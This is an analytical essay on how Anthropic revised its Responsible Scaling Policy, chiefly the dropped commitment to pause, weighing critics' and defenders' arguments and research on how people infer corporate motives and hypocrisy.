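Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to deal with catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using a model to make a bioweapon. It set out a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards at each level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy. It said perhaps the most notable part was the "commitment to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level.

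Anthropic also left itself room to change its promises. In the first version of the policy, it called them "iterative commitments" and compared the process to "building the airplane while flying it". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic could also loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent.

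The second version, published in October 2024, had a much wider escape clause in section 7.1.7. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including that from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to act. Williams and Freund note that this clause was in a footnote and made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

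The opening pages gave a firmer impression. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect in March, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which followed in May, both describe the policy in their first sentence as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and omits the commitment to pause. It turns several of the most demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. It does promise to keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do.

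| Version | Main promise | When Anthropic could go ahead without the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release if it cannot meet the safety procedures | In an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Much the same | If a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic admits the risk and lobbies for regulation |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep ASL-3 protections, publish its assessment of the risks, and try to match any rival's better safeguards at comparable cost | The policy no longer rules it out in general, but Anthropic must explain its reasoning |

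Anthropic must give that explanation in a Risk Report, which it promises to publish every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks others already create, the report needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it describes as "no hard commitments", so they are aspirations as this report uses the term.

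Later versions do not seem to have restored the promise. Anthropic lists three revisions between April and May 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a section called "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". The contents page of version 3.4 has no such section and lists the same main sections as version 3.0.

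### The definition of ASL-4

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, a smaller dispute began over another promise. In the first version of its policy, the company had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. This mattered because the definition would set out what Anthropic had to do before going further. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had cited this promise to a critic as a reason to think the policy would have conditions for halting after ASL-3.

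Anthropic partly defined the next level. It named some of the capabilities that would require stricter safeguards, such as fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and it indicated how secure its model weights would have to be. But Williams and Freund say it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

Anthropic at best half-kept the promise as it stood in 2023. If the promise was still in force in May 2025, this was probably a breach. If Anthropic had already replaced the promise when it rewrote the policy in October 2024, this was a revision, although anyone still relying on the original wording would have been just as disappointed.

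### Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He did not think it made sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", and he denied that the company was making a U-turn. The policy itself contains a similar argument that if Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world might be no safer.

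Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a fuller defence of it on the day it appeared, speaking for himself rather than the company. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the old policy gave Anthropic the wrong incentives. For example, he says that it created the pressure, described earlier, to find that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, and that some of its targets were too far away to motivate anyone.

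Under the ASL-3 rules, Anthropic had to make it much harder to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. This needed the cooperation of busy people in many departments, and Karnofsky believes it would not have happened without something like the policy. But people generally understood ASL-4 to require protection against hackers working for governments. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years, and he saw no way to build such protection in that time except by pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. Staff could try long shots or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He compares this to running, where someone trying to beat their own best time will probably run faster than someone aiming for the world record.

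He also says that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Many people thought the company was "binding itself to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky thinks this was a misunderstanding, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for it.

The third part of his defence is about regulation. When Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, he hoped governments would treat companies' voluntary safeguards as a minimum and then require them of every company. Political interest in AI safety was near its peak, and he expected it to lead to more than it did. He says getting one company to pause alone was never a main goal.

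Governments did pass some laws based on these policies, including SB 53 in California. A commenter on Karnofsky's post also pointed to the European Union's code of practice, under which companies should proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Because the companies make that judgement themselves, the code falls short of the regulation Karnofsky had hoped for.

The disappointment over regulation does not explain the timing. Karnofsky calls it "not a very recent update" and says the revision was mainly meant to correct flaws in the policy's design. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, so Anthropic published two more versions calling the policy a public commitment while the person working on its future wanted to replace it. That doesn't make those versions dishonest, because the change was still only a proposal. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the critics, reports that the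 board approved it only shortly before it was announced. But Anthropic would have been more candid if it had told readers in May 2025 that the commitment was under review.

### Breach or revision

Anthropic revised its policy when it withdrew the commitment to pause. It would have breached the commitment only if it had trained or released a model without the required safeguards while the commitment was in force. Mowshowitz comes closest to alleging this. He thinks that by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it was mostly relying on arguments that seemed reasonable to it rather than on fixed rules. He is criticizing how the company judged its model, and showing a breach would also require evidence that the model had crossed a threshold.

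Anthropic did not use the escape clause that some defenders point to. The clause applied only if a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, and it required Anthropic to raise the alarm. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can pass a threshold before any rival does. Mowshowitz compares the old clause to breaking the glass in an emergency, and describes the new position as holding back only if everyone else does. The clause shows that Anthropic never promised to pause in all circumstances, but not that readers should have expected the company to drop the promise altogether.

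Critics who say that Anthropic broke a promise often mean a promise not to withdraw its commitment to pause when that commitment became inconvenient. The written policy contained no such guarantee. If employees gave one in conversation, the revision broke it, even though Anthropic had not yet released anything it should have held back.

Anthropic announced the change before acting against the old rule, so nobody went on relying on a safeguard that the company had secretly abandoned. Mowshowitz gives it credit for this. However, version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, so although outsiders were warned of what the company might do in the future, they had no chance to object before the rule changed.

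### What people had been told

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. He says others told him they were ready to pause if they could not secure their models against government hackers. According to Habryka, none of them told him the commitment depended on what other companies did.

Most of this is one critic's account of private conversations, but one exchange is public. In 2023 someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would "actually pause". Hubinger replied, "The conditions under which Anthropic commits to pausing in the RSP are very clear," and accused the person of not having read the policy. Another employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, marked his agreement.

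Hubinger now says he was correcting a mistake about the text, not claiming that the text would never change. His words allow that reading. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would actually pause, and a reader would naturally take his answer as a statement about what the company would do. Habryka objects that the decision ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, a condition that was not in the text.

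Better evidence comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0. He wrote that much of the first version's text and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and included himself among those at fault. He also said the policy had played some role in recruiting people who worried about AI. Thomas had little to gain from admitting this, and his account agrees with Habryka's on the main point. Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic to the change, likewise say Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

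There is less evidence about who relied on that impression. The commenter aysja wrote under Karnofsky's post that many people had relied on the promise and made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about "who promised what" and who had made important decisions as a result. He had mostly seen people quote Hubinger.

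His request is reasonable. A person who took a job because of the policy could say when they took it, who gave them the assurance and what that person said. Habryka gives some detail but no names. He recalls people who wanted America to beat China to powerful AI. When he warned them that China would simply steal the models, they dismissed the warning because Anthropic had committed to preventing theft. Karnofsky says he doesn't remember hearing such assurances, but he joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025, so he would have missed many of the relevant conversations.

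On this evidence, some people outside Anthropic believed that the commitment was firmer than it was, partly because of what the company's employees said. That does not show that anyone lied, because an employee who said that Anthropic would pause, and believed it, was wrong but not dishonest. Hubinger appears to have believed it, since he predicted a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. To show deceit, a critic would need evidence that someone gave these assurances while knowing that the leadership would not pause.

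### Whether the change was justified

Habryka and Mowshowitz both think Anthropic was right to drop the promise, given that it was not going to keep it. Habryka says the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic should never have published it. Both also think the company should lose trust as a result. These views are consistent, because a company should say so as soon as it realises it can't keep a promise, but people may still be less willing to rely on it afterwards.

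Williams and Freund reach a similar view by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when it had to, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise and then used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding only a little to the danger. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why, and introduce other measures. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

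Their comparison is a better argument for Anthropic being honest that it doesn't intend to pause than for not pausing. Pausing is the worst of the three options only if the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. That may be true, but Anthropic would also like it to be true, and the policy documents can't show whether it is.

Karnofsky's argument about incentives has a similar gap. If the threat of a pause tempts a company to understate the danger of its models, the company could remove the threat, but it could also let someone else assess the danger. Karnofsky replies that outside review was still experimental, and that it was hard to find reviewers who were both competent and free of ties to Anthropic's staff. This was a fair concern in February 2026, but by October METR had employee-like access to the company. Removing the threat of a pause also leaves some pressure to understate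 the danger, because calling a model unacceptably dangerous in a Risk Report would still alarm customers and regulators.

Karnofsky's claim that tests do not give clear answers is better supported. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its model helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The early policies had assumed that a company would cross a recognisable line, pause, and persuade governments to act, but a company that paused in this "grey zone" might not persuade anyone.

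That is a good reason to redesign the thresholds, but a weaker one for having none that would stop the company, because uncertainty about a danger can also justify caution. Chris Painter of METR told Time that without clear thresholds the danger might rise slowly, with no single moment that raises alarm.

Williams and Freund make two further criticisms that Anthropic cannot easily answer by pointing to competition. The first is that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for it. Amodei's call in September for compulsory outside testing partly met this criticism. The second is that Anthropic could have made more promises that are easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it released any model above a certain level of capability. A rival's behaviour would not make either of these much harder to keep. Karnofsky's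 broader answer is that companies often choose the wrong commitments and then have to keep them, but this is not a very convincing objection to a board vote.

So the case for withdrawing an unachievable promise is good, and the case for replacing it with so few firm ones is weaker.

### Whether a revisable promise is a promise

Habryka argues that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He imagines a user asking LessWrong whether it might share private messages. LessWrong replies that its privacy policy clearly commits it to never sharing them. A week later it changes the policy, as the small print allows, and sends the user's messages to strangers.

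The example is effective because the user wrote the messages while the old policy was in force and cannot take them back. Anthropic's revision applied to future models, so in that respect it was less unfair. But people who had joined the company or publicly defended it because of the old policy were in much the same position as the user, since they could not undo what they had done.

Karnofsky replies that "we can revise anytime" is not remotely accurate, because the change took him about a year of hard work. That effort is part of the cost of withdrawing a promise, and a company weighs this cost against the cost of keeping the promise. If withdrawing would cost a company $100 million in staff time, lost recruits and lost goodwill, it will keep a promise to maintain a safeguard that costs $30 million, but not a promise to pause that costs $5 billion.

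A revisable promise can therefore influence a company a good deal without holding it to the most expensive part. Consistent with this, Anthropic built and kept the ASL-3 protections but withdrew its commitment to pause before it ever had to pause. This doesn't prove that the promise influenced Anthropic, which had other reasons to stop its models from helping terrorists. But it suggests that Habryka's claim is too strong for ordinary safeguards and about right for the pause, which was meant to apply when stopping would be most expensive.

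Revising the policy may also have become easier. Anthropic published four versions in the 29 months before February 2026, and then five, including version 3.0, in less than five months. Some of the later changes may be minor, and Karnofsky openly wanted less friction. Still, a reader of version 3.4 has less reason to assume that the next change is a year away than a reader of version 2.2 had.

A company could strengthen a revisable promise by also promising to wait before any weaker rule takes effect. If Anthropic had to give six months' notice and suddenly faced a pause costing $5 billion a year, it would still lose about $2.5 billion before it could end the pause. The delay would help less if the company saw the pause coming and gave notice early. Even then, employees, customers and legislators would have six months to respond.

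### What the change shows about motive

Anthropic's critics can easily find a commercial motive. Karnofsky thought a pause under the old policy could be "extremely damaging to the company", and Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to carry out a pause.

But a motive is ulterior only if it is undisclosed, and Karnofsky discloses this one. He says a safety policy should achieve as much as possible for each unit of "business pain", because he thinks unreasonable demands provoke a backlash against safety. To prove an ulterior motive, a critic would have to show that the safety arguments were a pretext and that Anthropic would have made the same change without believing them.

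The timing alone cannot show this. A company would want to announce the change before it had to pause, whether it had honestly concluded that pausing was useless or had never meant to pause. Karnofsky had argued for the change for a year, which makes it less likely that Anthropic invented its reasons in response to some event that February. Anthropic could still have had a commercial motive, since it had faced the prospect of an expensive pause all along.

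The openness of the announcement is mild evidence of good faith. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in Anthropic's position a company that had meant its promise would withdraw it 50% of the time, and one that had made it for show would do so 80% of the time. Suppose also that companies that had meant the promise would explain the withdrawal this openly 60% of the time, and companies that had made it for show 40%. The likelihood ratio in favour of "for show" is then

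(0.8 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.32/0.30 ≈ 1.07

Given these figures, the withdrawal and the explanation almost cancel out, so an observer should barely change their view of whether Anthropic was sincere when it made the commitment.

What Anthropic could have foreseen is more informative. On Holton's theory of weakness of will, giving up a resolution is suspect if the reasons for giving it up were predictable when it was made. Competition was predictable. As aysja points out, Anthropic had written in the first version that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Habryka says anyone familiar with computer security could also have told Anthropic that it would not be able to keep out government hackers. Karnofsky admits that in 2023 he thought this part of the commitment was unachievable if AI advanced very quickly, and expected people to "figure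 something out". But Anthropic could not easily have known how inconclusive its tests would be, or how little governments would do.

Anthropic therefore looks more like a company that promised too much and backed down than one that never meant its promise, though a change of mind also explains part of the revision. This judgement is tentative because Karnofsky was not at Anthropic in 2023 and cannot say what its leaders intended then. Board minutes from that year could help show their intentions. If the directors discussed how long the company could survive a pause and how they would pay for one, they probably meant the promise. If they discussed neither question, they were at least careless about a commitment they were describing to the British government as the policy's most notable feature.

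Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a significant sacrifice to pause for an extended period, and he has asked his readers to remind him if he forgets.

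## How critics and supporters infer ulterior motives

Few people say in advance, as Mowshowitz does, what would prove them wrong about a company. Most judge its motives as events unfold, and psychologists have found several ways these judgments go wrong.

### Reading motives from behaviour

*The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) describes a tendency to infer people's lasting character from behaviour that their situation entirely explains. In the classic experiments, participants who read an essay tended to think the writer believed its argument, even when they learned that someone had told the writer which side to take. Other psychologists have repeated this finding many times.

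An observer with this bias will think a company reckless for shortening its safety tests, even if any company facing the same rivals would have done so. The bias can also work in a company's favor, for example when an observer thinks it conscientious for publishing a report that the law requires.

Suspicion can make people more careful when they have not yet made up their minds. In experiments that the social psychologist Steven Fein and his colleagues published in the 1990s, some participants learned that a student had freely chosen a position that would please his professor. They thought harder about possible causes and mostly resisted concluding that the student meant what he wrote. They were willing to draw a strong conclusion once they learned something that made the other explanations less plausible. However, the participants had no stake in the student's sincerity, unlike someone who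 has spent years attacking or defending a company.

People may also expect the worst of someone with mixed motives. In *The worst-motive fallacy*, Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020) gave 323 people short stories about characters who had both a good and a bad reason for the same plan. In one, a politician wants to hire an unemployed engineer, partly to help him and partly to have him send misleading messages to her opponent's voters. The engineer refuses to send them. She can still give him honest work, or she can hire a hacker to mislead the voters.

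Participants rated each motive from −10 to +10 and predicted what the character would do. The worse they rated the bad motive compared with the good one, the more they expected the character to act on the bad one. The researchers accounted for people's tendency to also expect characters to act on extreme motives, whether good or bad.

They then registered a plan in advance and repeated the experiment with 967 people and twelve stories. The effect appeared again in the four original stories but not in the eight new ones, so it may depend on the details of the story. In both experiments, however, participants thought the characters were more likely to behave badly than they themselves were.

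These predictions may not have been mistakes. Most politicians don't plan to send voters to the polls on the wrong day, and one who does may well hire the hacker. The experiments are more worrying when a bad motive is merely possible, because an observer can imagine one for almost any company.

Feeling watched can make people suspicious too. *The Sinister Attribution Error* (Kramer, 1994) draws on research showing that people who feel under scrutiny overestimate how much attention others pay them, then take others' behaviour too personally and distrust their motives. Employees of a much-criticised company might therefore hear an ordinary question as an attack, and a critic who thinks the company is watching him might take a slow reply as a snub.

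### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic reported an experiment in which 103 students read 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant and said how each would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news reduced trust much more than good news raised it. The only good news that raised trust a lot was the creation of a local advisory board with legal power to shut the plant down.

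Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found a similar imbalance when they surveyed about 400 people in Britain on genetically modified food, but prior opinions explained much of it. People who were clearly for or against the technology interpreted the same events to fit their views. Bad news influenced people more than good news mainly when their views were in the middle.

Giving bad news more weight than good news can be reasonable. Suppose careful managers pass 99% of inspections and careless ones pass 90%. A failure is ten times as likely under careless managers, while a pass is only 1.1 times as likely under careful ones, so a failure is stronger evidence. People are biased when they give a failure more weight than these ratios justify, or ignore a long run of passes.

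### Why people dislike hypocrites

Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand argued in 2017 that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of others falsely signals that they behave well themselves. In their experiments, participants thought better of people who condemned a wrong, and found condemnation more convincing than a direct claim to behave well. Participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied about behaving well without condemning others. They did not think badly of people who condemned a wrong and admitted to doing it themselves, but admitting to an unrelated wrong did not help.

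This theory would explain some of the anger at Anthropic. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei regularly used the phrases "unlike Sam" and "unlike OpenAI" when he updated his staff. Comparisons like these win trust, but they also make Anthropic look worse when it does what OpenAI does. The theory also suggests that a company would do better to admit that it shares the faults it criticizes in its rivals.

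Six experiments published in 2024 tested how people react when a company's account of its social or environmental record conflicts with other information. In the second through fifth, participants rated the company's hypocrisy on a seven-point scale. The sixth used the same scale to compare a company with a good reputation and one with a bad one.

| Experiment | People analysed | What participants saw | Result |
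|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 338 | An invented company hides its decline from the public, or admits it | They preferred the company that admitted it |
| 2 | 300 | Caterpillar's green claims, with or without an article about its lobbying against climate action | 5.27 with the article, 3.03 without |
| 3 | 185 | An invented company and a magazine agree or disagree about its record | 4.34 if they disagree, 3.81 if they agree |
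| 4 | 107 | An invented company claims progress, and half the participants also see a magazine report a decline | More perceived hypocrisy, and less interest in buying, investing or working there |
| 5 | 156 | An invented company's green goals, with or without an article about its political spending | 1.31 points higher with the article |
| 6 | 450 | Clorox or Monsanto claims progress, and a magazine reports lobbying, no progress, or nothing | Clorox rose by about 1.3 points after either report, Monsanto by 0.5 to 0.6 |

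In the sixth experiment, participants judged a company that had made no progress toward its stated goals about as hypocritical as one that had lobbied against them. The researchers concluded that even companies that seem to mean well can suffer for poor results.

Two features of the study weaken the evidence for that conclusion. The companies with poor results had published graphs showing improvement, so participants may have thought these companies were lying rather than just failing. The hypocrisy scale also covered whether the company kept its promises and put its words into action, so a participant who thought a company was sincere but unreliable would have given it a fairly high score for hypocrisy.

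In most of the experiments, the comparison group saw no bad news, which makes it hard to separate dislike of inconsistency from dislike of bad news. The third experiment included companies whose bad results both sources agreed on, and there the difference was only about half a point. The researchers found the basic effect repeatedly, but always with the same scale, so a replication by an independent team using a different scale would be a better test.

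The finding about reputation is also tentative because it is based on two companies, and participants already thought badly of Monsanto, which left its score less room to rise. Ioannou and colleagues had found in 2023 that a good reputation weakened the effect of greenwashing on customer satisfaction.

A public outcry about hypocrisy is weak evidence of bad motives, because it may show only that a company performed worse than it claimed. Companies that talk a lot about morality also probably face the accusation more often. Hafenbrädl and Waeger found in 2021 that people saw more hypocrisy in companies that gave moral reasons for their good works than in those that gave business reasons.

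### Mistakes about motives and the sound reasoning close to them

**Inferring a motive from who benefits.** A locksmith who tells a burgled family to change their locks will earn money if they do, but an honest locksmith would give the same advice. His profit is better evidence of his motive if it explains something his stated reason does not, such as why he recommended the most expensive lock for a garden shed. One can test a company the same way by asking which details of its decision would have been different if it had cared only about its stated goal.

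**Dismissing a claim because of its source.** Suppose a statistician who works for a tobacco company says he has examined its private records and found nothing alarming. His employer matters, because his listeners have to take his word for it. But if he points out an arithmetic error in a rival's study, they can check the arithmetic themselves, and his employer has no bearing on whether he is right. A conflict of interest does justify checking more carefully, particularly for evidence he might have left out.

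**Treating every act as confirmation.** A critic may say that a company supports one safety bill for publicity and opposes the next out of greed. Both explanations may be true, but if the bills are alike, supporting one and opposing the other can't both be evidence of bad motives. Suppose a sincere company would support a certain bill 80% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time, and the critic initially thinks the company is equally likely to be either. If the company opposes the bill, the probability that it is insincere rises from 50% to 67%. If the company supports the bill, that probability has to fall, here to 43%. Supporters make the same mistake when they praise a company as principled for refusing to compromise and as pragmatic for compromising. Critics and supporters can reasonably fit a surprising act into their existing theory of a company if they accept that the theory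 has become less likely.

Most lapses have a plausible innocent explanation, so a supporter who considers them one at a time may never change her mind. Suppose a company has seven lapses, each 1.3 times as likely at an untrustworthy company as at a trustworthy one. Each is weak evidence alone, but if they are independent, together they multiply the odds that the company is untrustworthy by 1.3⁷, or about 6.3. The supporter can reasonably consider the explanations one by one if she keeps track of the combined evidence. She should also allow for lapses that share a cause, and for the good conduct that a list of lapses leaves out.

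**Trusting people because one knows them.** An employee who has questioned her chief executive for years has evidence that outsiders lack. She may know whether he admits mistakes and whether his past predictions about the company came true. But if he is good at reassuring people, feeling reassured after a conversation is poor evidence, because she would feel much the same whether or not he was trustworthy. Her knowledge of his character is also little help in predicting what the company will do under pressure from investors or a rival. Her trust is better founded if she can name occasions when he kept a promise even though breaking it would have benefited the company.

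### Samin's case against Anthropic

Most of these problems came up in late November 2025, when Mikhail Samin published a long post calling Anthropic untrustworthy. Samin thinks that making AI more capable the way it is done now could destroy everything he loves. He wanted Anthropic's employees to press its leaders for answers and to consider stopping work on new capabilities.

Samin's first complaint was that Amodei had privately led several people to believe that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI, and would release models only after competitors had released equally capable ones. According to Samin, two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and the former FTX executive Nishad Singh, took this as a commitment. The writer Gwern had a similar impression after talking to Amodei in 2022, though Samin was unsure whether Gwern saw it as a promise. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3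 Opus and described it as leading the frontier.

Some employees reportedly said the policy had been a strategy and never an explicit commitment. Nobody has published Amodei's exact words, so outsiders can't tell which it was. The listeners are less likely to have misheard him, since several came away with the same idea. One observer whom Samin quoted argued that this was serious even if Amodei had only been unclear, because people should then be slower to rely on his other reassurances.

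The evidence about severance agreements is better. Some departing employees had signed agreements not to criticise Anthropic and not to reveal that they had signed. Anthropic addressed the practice publicly only in July 2024, after Oliver Habryka drew attention to it and two months after a scandal over similar agreements at OpenAI. Co-founder Sam McCandlish then said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". But Neel Nanda, who had signed one, said his was very explicit that he could not discuss it.

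McCandlish's description was therefore wrong about at least one agreement. Habryka called it a lie, but McCandlish might have relied on a careless summary. Either way, the agreements make Anthropic's earlier record harder to judge, because former employees who stayed silent may not have been free to speak.

Samin also accused Anthropic of weakening laws it claimed to want. Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that AI models should have to pass tests before release. The following year, Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, a California safety bill. It opposed penalties imposed before any harm had occurred or was imminent, and a new state agency to set safety requirements. By Samin's count, the legislature fully granted five of Anthropic's requests, partly granted three and refused one. Anthropic still did not formally support the bill, which the governor vetoed.

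Some of the worst allegations, including the claim that Anthropic tried to kill the bill, depend on sources Samin did not name. He also said the company had fought hard against a rule about checking customers' identities, which hardly affected Anthropic but mattered to Amazon, one of its main investors. If he is right, Amazon's interests would explain the lobbying better than Anthropic's concern for safety does, unless Anthropic had a good objection to the rule's wording.

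Another allegation concerns Jack Clark's warning that the fines in New York's RAISE Act posed "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models, so the warning was at best very misleading. Samin called it a lie because Clark must have known about the threshold, which is reasonable to infer about a policy chief but not proven.

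Samin said Anthropic had quietly removed promises from its Responsible Scaling Policy. For example, the first version promised to manage the company's finances so it could afford a pause. The October 2024 version left this promise out, and its list of changes did not mention the removal. Readers can confirm both omissions by comparing the documents, without knowing why anyone made the change.

### Ngo's objections and the replies

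Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed that there was a good deal of evidence that Anthropic had done "shady things", and thought collecting it was useful. But he thought the post was meant to lower trust in Anthropic rather than to understand the company, and advised people to treat the post as a list of links.

Ngo complained that "untrustworthy" was too vague without a standard of comparison, since Samin could have meant that Anthropic was worse than other AI companies, companies in general, or an ideal. He also said that leaders sometimes have to change their minds, and that the post didn't consider how far this explained the gaps between their words and their actions.

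When Samin asked for examples of unfairness, Ngo cited the claim that Anthropic had become as focused on selling products as OpenAI was. He said that supporting this claim would require comparing how the two companies divided their staff, computing power and executives' time. He would have preferred fewer accusations with better evidence for each.

Samin replied that a simple conclusion can be accurate, and that a system with many parts can still be untrustworthy as a whole. He also copied some of Ngo's criticism and applied it to Ngo's own comment, to show that the comment didn't meet the same standard. Ngo answered that he held a prominent post with a strong headline to a higher standard than a comment he had begun by saying he was confused.

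Another reader made a better reply, arguing that Anthropic had made explicit statements and then acted against them, so people could ask, without deciding what anyone had intended, whether it would keep its next commitment. The reader also thought that any plan to work with strangers would fail if it depended on guessing their psychology.

This works for some of Samin's evidence. A former employee who signed a secret agreement, or a legislator who heard Clark's warning, has reason to check what Anthropic says later, whatever its motive was. It works less well for the frontier models, where people dispute whether Anthropic had promised anything.

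Samin answered the point about changing one's mind by arguing that people who are honestly learning should sometimes become more cautious and sometimes less, whereas Anthropic's leaders kept moving towards being less responsible. If honest changes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of six in a row reducing caution would be 1 in 64.

However, the changes were not independent, since stronger competition could explain several of them. Samin was also collecting bad examples, so he was unlikely to list changes in the other direction. At least one has happened since then. Anthropic argued against a new safety agency in 2024, but in 2026 Amodei called for one that could block dangerous models. Even if he gave up little by doing so, his call does not fit a steady shift towards less regulation.

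Ngo was right that the post did not fully support its headline. Samin would have had to scrutinize Anthropic's rivals equally to say that it is less trustworthy than they are, and he wrote that they were worse. His narrower claims do not need this comparison, because a misleading statement about a bill is misleading even if every other company made a worse one.

### What the participants had at stake

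Ngo was friends with Habryka and with the founders of a biotechnology company, all of whom Samin had criticised before, and this gave Ngo a reason to think badly of Samin. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. If anything, that gave him a reason to want Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, to look bad, so it doesn't explain why he objected to an attack on Anthropic.

Ngo's remarks about Samin himself were less helpful. He noted that Samin and another critic he disagreed with were both Russian, and wondered whether life in Russia had taught them to expect bad faith from people in power. Samin objected to being attacked over his origins. Even if Ngo had guessed correctly, that would have shown nothing about whether Anthropic had used secret agreements.

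Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, rejected the claims that it had tried to kill SB 1047 and that it had behaved better than its rivals only because of staff pressure. He called the claim that it had weakened the bill "complicated", because he thought Anthropic had been trying to get a weaker bill that might succeed in place of a strong one that could not. He said that he had private information to the contrary and had written down what would make him resign.

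His job gives him better information and a reason to defend his employer. Outsiders can assess his argument about the bill, but they have to trust him about the private information. His list of reasons to resign would be stronger evidence if he published it, because others could then see whether Anthropic had come close to meeting any of them.

Many readers were also arguing about whether Anthropic was good for the world, which is a different question from whether its leaders can be trusted. One reader pointed out that people can forgive ordinary corporate compromises if they think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but not if they think it probably will. An employee could believe the world is better off with Anthropic and still decide not to trust what its leaders say.

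### Warnings as marketing or regulatory capture

Six weeks before Samin accused Anthropic of doing too little for regulation, David Sacks had accused it of doing too much. Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting startups.

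Some critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to an industry's own advantage, for example by backing rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Others say that warnings about AI are marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and therefore worth buying. Either charge could be true without the other. A company could exaggerate its models' abilities to impress investors and still oppose every new law, or it could support burdensome laws while telling customers that its models are perfectly safe.

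The theory of capture is plausible because the cost of paperwork doesn't grow in proportion to a company's size. If a law cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $65 billion in revenue would spend about 0.008% of it on compliance, while one with $600 million would spend about 0.8%, roughly a hundred times the share.

Amodei replied that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. This is only a partial answer, because most startups that buy Claude don't train competing models. His better reply was that SB 53 exempts smaller companies, though a company that had just grown past the threshold would still bear the cost of complying. Anthropic's main competitors, OpenAI and Google, can afford the paperwork as easily as Anthropic can.

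Anthropic's work on SB 1047 also fits badly with a plan to burden rivals with regulation, since it asked for less enforcement. A critic could reply that Anthropic wants mild laws that match what it already does, so that it can look responsible without changing anything. That is a reasonable but different theory, and if it is right, Anthropic will oppose any law that would force it to change. Someone who accuses Anthropic of greed both for supporting laws and for weakening them should say which laws a sincere company would have supported.

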